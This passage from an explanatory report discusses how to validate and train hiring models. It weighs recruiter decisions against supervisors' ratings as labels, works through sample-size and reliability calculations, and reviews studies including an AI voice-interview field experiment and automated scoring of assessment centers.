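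This is a good argument for using ratings to decide whom to promote, but a weaker one for using them to train a model, because a model learns only the part of the label that the application can predict. The application contains the sporting background in full, but the test score captures only a little of performance. If k is the label's weight on sporting background divided by its weight on the test score, the model's validity is therefore .30 ÷ √(1 + k²).

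| Label | k | Validity of a model trained on it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions of recruiters who ignore the trait | 0 | .30 |
| Decisions of recruiters who weight the trait and the test equally | 1 | .21 |
| Supervisors' ratings | 1.67 | .15 |
| Decisions of recruiters who weight the trait three times as heavily | 3 | .09 |

Ratings are the better label here only if the recruiters' k is above 1.67. A recruiter who screens for a club membership in half a minute could easily be above it, and one who follows a scoring guide could easily be below. The case for ratings is stronger if supervisors care less about the trait, or if the application is more informative about performance.

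To find out which case applies, an employer would have to train one model on hiring decisions and another on performance ratings, then compare both models' predictions with a measure of the work that came from neither recruiters nor hiring managers. For cashiers, this could be scanning speed and errors at the till. Other jobs need something like the tests from the US Army's research in the 1980s, which Sackett and colleagues describe. Soldiers carried out set tasks, such as fixing a broken radio, while a trained observer checked off each step. These tests are still a deficient measure, because they show what people can do while someone is watching but not how hard they work on an ordinary day.

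The closest existing comparison, at the company with 296 rated hires, used the ratings to check models trained on other labels, so it does not test a model trained on ratings. Before training one, most employers could compare ratings of the same worker from supervisors who helped to hire that worker and supervisors who did not. If a sporting background predicts only the ratings from supervisors who helped with hiring, the preference is the hiring managers' own, and the employer can train on the other ratings. If it predicts both sets, either the trait helps with the work or both groups of supervisors like it, and the employer needs a measure that doesn't depend on their opinion to tell which.

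## What a better training target would require

An employer that wants a measure of work unaffected by personal preferences, such as a liking for rowers, has to design it before the workers arrive. The main burdens are staff time and the wait for data, which build up only as fast as the company hires.

### Measures that cover the job

The usual starting point is a job analysis, a study of what people in a job do and what they need in order to do it well. A psychologist interviews and watches workers, lists their tasks, and asks workers and supervisors to rate how often each task comes up and how much it matters. Morelli calls these studies "bedrock data-collection activities". The employer then looks for measures of the important tasks, instead of using whatever data its software already stores.

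Suppose a job analysis for business analysts gives accurate work a weight of .5, explaining results .3 and meeting deadlines .2. The project software records whether analysts meet deadlines, so that is the easiest label to collect. But if the three parts are uncorrelated and vary equally, meeting deadlines correlates only .2 ÷ √(.5² + .3² + .2²) = .32 with overall performance. A model that predicted deadlines perfectly would therefore have a validity of .32, compared with .81 for a model that predicted accuracy perfectly.

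The employer has to repeat the analysis for each kind of job, and again when the work changes. Morelli suggests that AI can make the analyses quicker and more thorough, which would help companies with dozens of job titles.

### More raters, or measured work

One supervisor's rating has a reliability of about .65. Averaging two supervisors' ratings raises it to 2 × .65 ÷ (1 + .65) = .79, and averaging three raises it to .85. A second rating takes only a few minutes per worker, but it requires a second supervisor who has seen enough of the work to judge it, and many jobs don't have one.

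Counts of output don't depend on a rater's judgment, but they need to be adjusted for unequal opportunity. Suppose one insurance agent sells 120 policies a year in a territory where the average is 130, and another sells 90 where the average is 70. The first agent sells more, but is 10 below the local average, while the second is 20 above it. Subtracting the average for people who work under the same conditions puts the agents' sales on a common scale.

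Subtracting the territory average from each agent's results goes wrong if the company gives its best agents the best territories, because it then removes a real difference between agents. Rotating people or assigning territories at random would solve this, though few sales managers would agree to it. The averages also require several people in each territory, which small firms don't have.

### Ratings from people who did not hire the worker

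Because managers tend to favor the people they chose, the ratings should come from supervisors who had no part in the hiring. Those supervisors also shouldn't know the model's score, which could bias their ratings. Hiding the score costs almost nothing, but it means that nobody can use the score after hiring to decide who gets training or the best projects. Using it that way could make the score look more accurate than it is, since workers given better projects will probably do better work.

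Finding independent supervisors is harder, because many companies let managers pick their own teams. If only two in five hires have a supervisor who did not choose them, the company needs two and a half times as many hires to collect the same number of usable ratings.

### How many workers an employer needs

Researchers usually plan for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that really exists, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of workers needed to detect a correlation r is approximately:

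n = (2.80 ÷ z)² + 3, where z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

A study needs 194 workers to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .20 with a 5% risk of a false positive. For a correlation of .10 it needs 783, because halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of workers. These figures come from the formula n = (2.80/z)² + 3, where z is the Fisher transformation of the correlation (.203 for a correlation of .20) and 2.80 is the sum of 1.96 for the 5% risk and .84 for 80% power.

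Those figures assume a perfect measure of performance. Using a single supervisor's rating reduces a true correlation of .20 to .20 × √.65 = .16, and detecting that takes 300 workers. If the employer has already used the score to hire the top 10% of applicants, range restriction reduces the correlation further.

| Correlation between score and true performance, among applicants | Workers needed with a perfect measure | With one supervisor's rating | With one rating, when the employer hired the top 10% on the score |
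|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | 85 | 132 | about 730 |
| .20 | 194 | 300 | about 1,720 |
| .10 | 783 | 1,206 | about 7,080 |

A second supervisor's ratings cut the 300 to 247, so extra ratings can partly make up for having few hires. The last column is a reason to test a score before using it. An employer can record the scores, hide them from the people making hiring decisions, and compare them with performance later.

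The company that Li and colleagues studied hired about 130 people a year in the jobs they examined. It would need more than two years to collect 300 ratings if every new hire got one, and nearly six years if only two in five had an independent supervisor. The researchers had usable ratings for 180 people. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation between a score and performance only if the true correlation is at least .26.

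All of this is for checking one finished score. Training a model takes more data, because each weight it estimates contains some random error. With ordinary fitting and no penalty on large weights, the expected correlation between the model's score and its label is roughly:

ρ² ÷ √(ρ² + k × (1 − ρ²) ÷ n)

Here ρ is the correlation that the best possible weights would reach, k is the number of inputs and n is the number of rated workers. Errors in the weights add variation to the score without making it more accurate. These errors grow with k and shrink with n.

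In the lens model example, the best weights had a validity of .40 and a model of the recruiters had a validity of .24. The table gives the validity of a model trained on single supervisors' ratings in the same example, assuming that the ratings contain no shared taste and that the rated workers are a fair sample of applicants.

| Rated workers | Validity with 10 inputs | Validity with 106 inputs |
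|---|---|---|
| 100 | .29 | .13 |
| 200 | .33 | .17 |
| 500 | .37 | .24 |
| 2,000 | .39 | .33 |

The outcome-trained model needs about 500 rated workers to match the model of the recruiters when it uses 106 inputs, as Li and colleagues did, and about 50 when it uses 10. This comparison favors the short list because it assumes that 10 inputs contain as much information as 106, which is rarely true. A penalty on large weights would also improve the results in the right-hand column. Even so, an employer with a few hundred hires should carefully choose a handful of inputs, as Sajjadiani and colleagues did for teachers.

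### Pooling data across employers

Employers with too few hires can combine their records, as Rothstein's group did for supervisors at 79 organizations. Each employer's average rating first has to be subtracted from its workers' ratings, which also removes any real difference in quality between the employers' workforces.

The employers also have to want similar things. If any two employers' ideal formulas correlate .8, a formula averaged over many employers would correlate about √.8 = .89 with each one's ideal, and the best possible validity would fall from .40 to .36. At a correlation of .5 it would fall to .28, which is still higher than the .24 of a model of the recruiters. At correlations below about .36, an employer would do better to model its own recruiters. So pooling can still be the better choice when employers differ fairly widely, provided the pool is big enough to estimate the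 weights well.

A shared model also makes the same mistakes at every employer that uses it, which could lead to the kind of repeated rejection that Bommasani and colleagues found in pymetrics' records. Employers that pool their training data can reduce this risk by adding their own measures to the common score, but they can't remove it.

### Admitting some rejected applicants by lottery

Better ratings still cover only the people the employer hired. To learn about the others, it can hire a small random sample of the applicants it would otherwise reject.

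Suppose a company receives 10,000 applications, interviews 500 people and rejects 9,500. It then picks 95 of the rejected applicants (1%) at random and interviews them too, without telling the interviewers who was picked this way. If three of the 95 do well enough to hire, each represents 100 rejected applicants, so the company estimates that it turned away about 300 good candidates. Every rejected applicant had the same known chance of an interview, so the company doesn't need the assumptions behind Li and colleagues' reweighting. An exploration bonus instead gives the extra interviews to unfamiliar applicants, which can teach a model faster but doesn't directly estimate how the rejected group would have done.

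The lottery adds 19% to the number of interviews, and one year of it gives only a rough estimate of how many good candidates were turned away. With three successes among 95, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60 to 850.

A lottery for actual jobs would be slower. If an employer filled 200 posts a year, it could give 190 to the applicants who scored highest and ten to rejected applicants chosen by lottery. If the score had a validity of .24 and the employer normally hired the top 10% of applicants, average performance across the 200 hires would fall by only about .02 of a standard deviation. But collecting 200 lottery hires would take 20 years.

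The best-known evidence of this kind comes from the University of Texas medical school at Houston. In 1979 the school had interviewed about 800 applicants and picked its class of 150 when the state legislature required it to take 50 more. It filled the places with people it had interviewed and rejected. DeVaul, Jervey and colleagues (1987), in *Medical School Performance of Initially Rejected Students*, followed both groups through medical school and the first year after graduation. They found no meaningful difference in dropout rates, grades for classroom and clinical work, or performance in that first year. Academic and demographic facts accounted for only 28% of the difference in how the admissions committee had rated the two groups, so most of the difference came from interviewers' and committee members' impressions.

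This result is strong evidence that the interviewers were not highly accurate, but only moderate evidence that they lacked the weak accuracy typical of interviewers. It doesn't prove that interviews are worthless, though people often cite it as proof. With 50 students in one group and 150 in the other, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about .46 standard deviations and would often have missed a smaller one. If the interviewers had rated the groups two standard deviations apart, a validity of .19 would produce a gap of .38 standard deviations, which a study this size would detect about two times in three.

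Everyone in the study had also done well enough on paper to get an interview, so it provides no evidence about the applicants whom the school had screened out earlier. Four years of teaching may also have narrowed gaps that an employer would notice in the first month. The school chose the extra students from the rejected applicants who were still available in late spring, so they may have been weaker than a random sample, which would make their results more impressive.

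Most objections to deliberately selecting applicants by lottery concern harm. Airline pilots should not be chosen this way, and in any job a poor hire burdens colleagues and often loses the post within months. If the number of places is fixed, each lottery winner also displaces someone the recruiters preferred. These problems shrink if the lottery leads only to an interview, adds places instead of reallocating them, and covers only applicants who meet the legal and safety requirements. Some harm remains, because applicants with little chance of success still spend time on the interview.

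### An experiment with 70,000 applicants

Random assignment can also test a hiring process directly. Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, ran such a test with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines for large American and European clients. The company received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025 and found 67,056 eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two.

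The AI told applicants that it was an AI and interviewed them for 10 to 20 minutes on up to 14 topics, using the same guide as the human interviewers. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed each applicant's interview and test scores and decided whether to make an offer.

| Share of all applicants who | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
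|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Still worked there after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

For every 1,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about eight more people in work after a month, with a margin of error of roughly four. Detecting a gap that small takes about 12,000 applicants in each group, far more than most employers see.

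Recruiters gave higher interview scores to applicants whom the AI had interviewed, and the share of offers that led to someone starting work rose from 65% to 68%. If recruiters had simply been more generous to these applicants, that share should have fallen, because a lower standard should have brought in weaker candidates.

The gain came before the first day of work. The AI interviews led to more offers, and a larger share of the people who accepted turned up and got through the client's checks and training. Of the people who started, 82% in both groups were still there a month later. In Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*, Jabarian said the retention advantage lasted for up to four months. A revised version of the study, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), also found no decline in the productivity of the people hired.

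The most likely explanation is that the AI collected more information. Its interviews covered a median of nine topics, compared with five for human recruiters, who more often ended an interview early because an applicant failed some requirement. In lens model terms, recruiters received better and more uniform cues, which raises the maximum accuracy of anyone's predictions. The experiment did not change who weighed the cues, and it did not test a model trained on recruiters' past decisions.

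The comparison has flaws. Human recruiters judged their own interviews, while someone who had not taken part judged the AI's. Recruiters also knew whether a human or the AI had conducted each interview they reviewed. The AI had technical failures in 7% of its interviews, and 5% of applicants ended theirs because they didn't want to talk to a machine. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews. Jabarian accepted an unpaid post as the company's chief AI economist after the study ended. Zhao and Wei caution that the results may not apply widely because they come from one provider, one labor market and one kind of job. Whether a new hire turns up and stays a month is a useful measure in an industry where up to 60% of staff leave each year, but it covers little of what makes a good agent.

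The company's recruiters had expected the opposite result. In a survey, 48% forecast lower retention after AI interviews and 13% forecast higher. An employer that relied on their opinion would probably not have run the experiment.

Another field experiment tested a model on a label closer to the work, whether new hires became eligible for a bonus. *Improving AI Hiring*, from 190researchblog, reports that the most useful inputs were people's self-reported patience and risk aversion and their confidence in their test answers. The model still predicted bonus eligibility when the researchers applied it to new applicants, some of whom adjusted their answers to look better. That check is important for any model built on current employees, because they have less reason to exaggerate than applicants do.

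### Scoring leaders' written answers

An assessment center puts candidates through simulated work problems while trained assessors rate them. Bronkhorst and Becker (2026), in *Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection*, tested whether a model could do the rating. Dolan (2026), in *Can an algorithm judge a future leader?*, describes how they built the model. They collected about 33 million words of answers written by 15,411 applicants for leadership jobs between 2012 and 2021. A program grouped words and ideas that tended to occur together, and psychologists interpreted the groups as 38 competencies, such as strategic thinking. Experts then labeled examples of each competency so the model could learn to recognize it in new answers.

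In one test, the model and three experienced assessors scored the same 1,168 applicants from 52 organizations, and their overall scores correlated .63. In another, Bronkhorst and Becker compared the model's scores for 80 leaders at a manufacturing company with the leaders' career progress and with human ratings. Across the study, the model's agreement with assessors ranged from .63 to .73, and its validity against outside criteria ranged from .51 to .54. It also used more of the rating scale than the assessors, who tended to give everyone similar marks.

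A validity above .50 would beat structured interviews, but the evidence is thin. In a group of 80, an observed correlation of .51 is compatible with a true correlation of .33 to .66. Career progress also consists of other managers' promotion decisions, so the same tastes can affect both the label and the test. Senior people may write better answers about business problems because they have had more practice. Bronkhorst works for an assessment company, Evalex Talent Solutions.

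The model's training is still instructive because experts marked where particular behaviors appeared in the text instead of labeling applicants as hired or rejected. Einhorn's doctors similarly coded features of a biopsy.

### What validation standards require

The main official US guidance on checking hiring methods is the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The law firm Seyfarth explains that the guidelines cover how employers test hiring methods for adverse impact and validate those that have it. An employer that validates a score against job performance must use criteria that represent important parts of the work.

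The federal government is moving to withdraw the Guidelines. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that they were unlawful and unconstitutional because they encouraged employers to consider race. OPM, the federal government's personnel office, then removed them from its hiring rules, though federal agencies must still use job-related methods based on sound job analysis. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, has asked the White House to review its own proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, a note from the law firm NT Lakis, describes the effect of OPM's change on private employers as limited.

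The Civil Rights Act remains in force even when guidance is withdrawn. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law's test for any screening device is still "does it actually measure what the job requires?" A hiring model's agreement with past recruiters would be weak evidence that it meets this test.

The psychologists' society SIOP publishes its own *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (fifth edition, 2018), which are professional advice with no legal force. Morelli considers them fully relevant to AI tools and suggests that buyers ask, for example, how the vendor defined the skills that matter, what evidence it has of validity, and why the results should hold at the buyer's company. A vendor that offers only an AUC for predicting interviews can't answer the last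 two questions.

The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. Developers will have to use relevant and representative training data, check the data for bias, reach an appropriate level of accuracy and allow for human oversight. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027. The duties don't specifically require developers to show that a score predicts job performance, so a developer could try to satisfy the accuracy rule by testing the model against recruiters' decisions.

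### Where a decision-trained model is good enough

An employer that has already validated a human screen can reasonably train a model to reproduce it. *Automatic scoring of speeded interpersonal assessment center exercises via machine learning* (2023) tested this by training language-processing models to predict assessors' ratings of short role-plays, which are accurate but expensive. The models recovered most of the differences between candidates in the overall ratings, and replacing one or more assessors with the models preserved the validity of the result. The models matched the assessors more closely on exercises where the assessors agreed with each other. The study was exploratory, but it compared the models with an outside criterion as well as with the assessors.

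Even if the model only copies the interviewers, it can predict job performance better than an unstructured interview does. If a structured interview has a validity of .42 and the model's scores correlate .8 with the interviewers' ratings, the model's validity is about .34, compared with .19 for an unstructured interview. The model may do better than the interviewers if their inconsistency is mostly noise.

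The model has to work from the same evidence as the people it copies, such as a transcript of the interview. A model that predicts interviewers' verdicts from résumés loses most of the verdicts' accuracy, as the estimate of .11 for Li and colleagues' hiring model suggests. The employer should also keep people scoring a random sample of candidates, to notice when the applicants or the job change and the model stops matching their scores.

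Some employers want a model only to rank applications so that recruiters read the most promising first. This is harmless if the recruiters read every application. If they stop once they have filled their interview slots, the model has in effect rejected everyone further down the list. Few employers have checked whether their recruiters' choices in résumé screening predict job performance, so a model that saves those recruiters time may only speed up a screen of unknown value.
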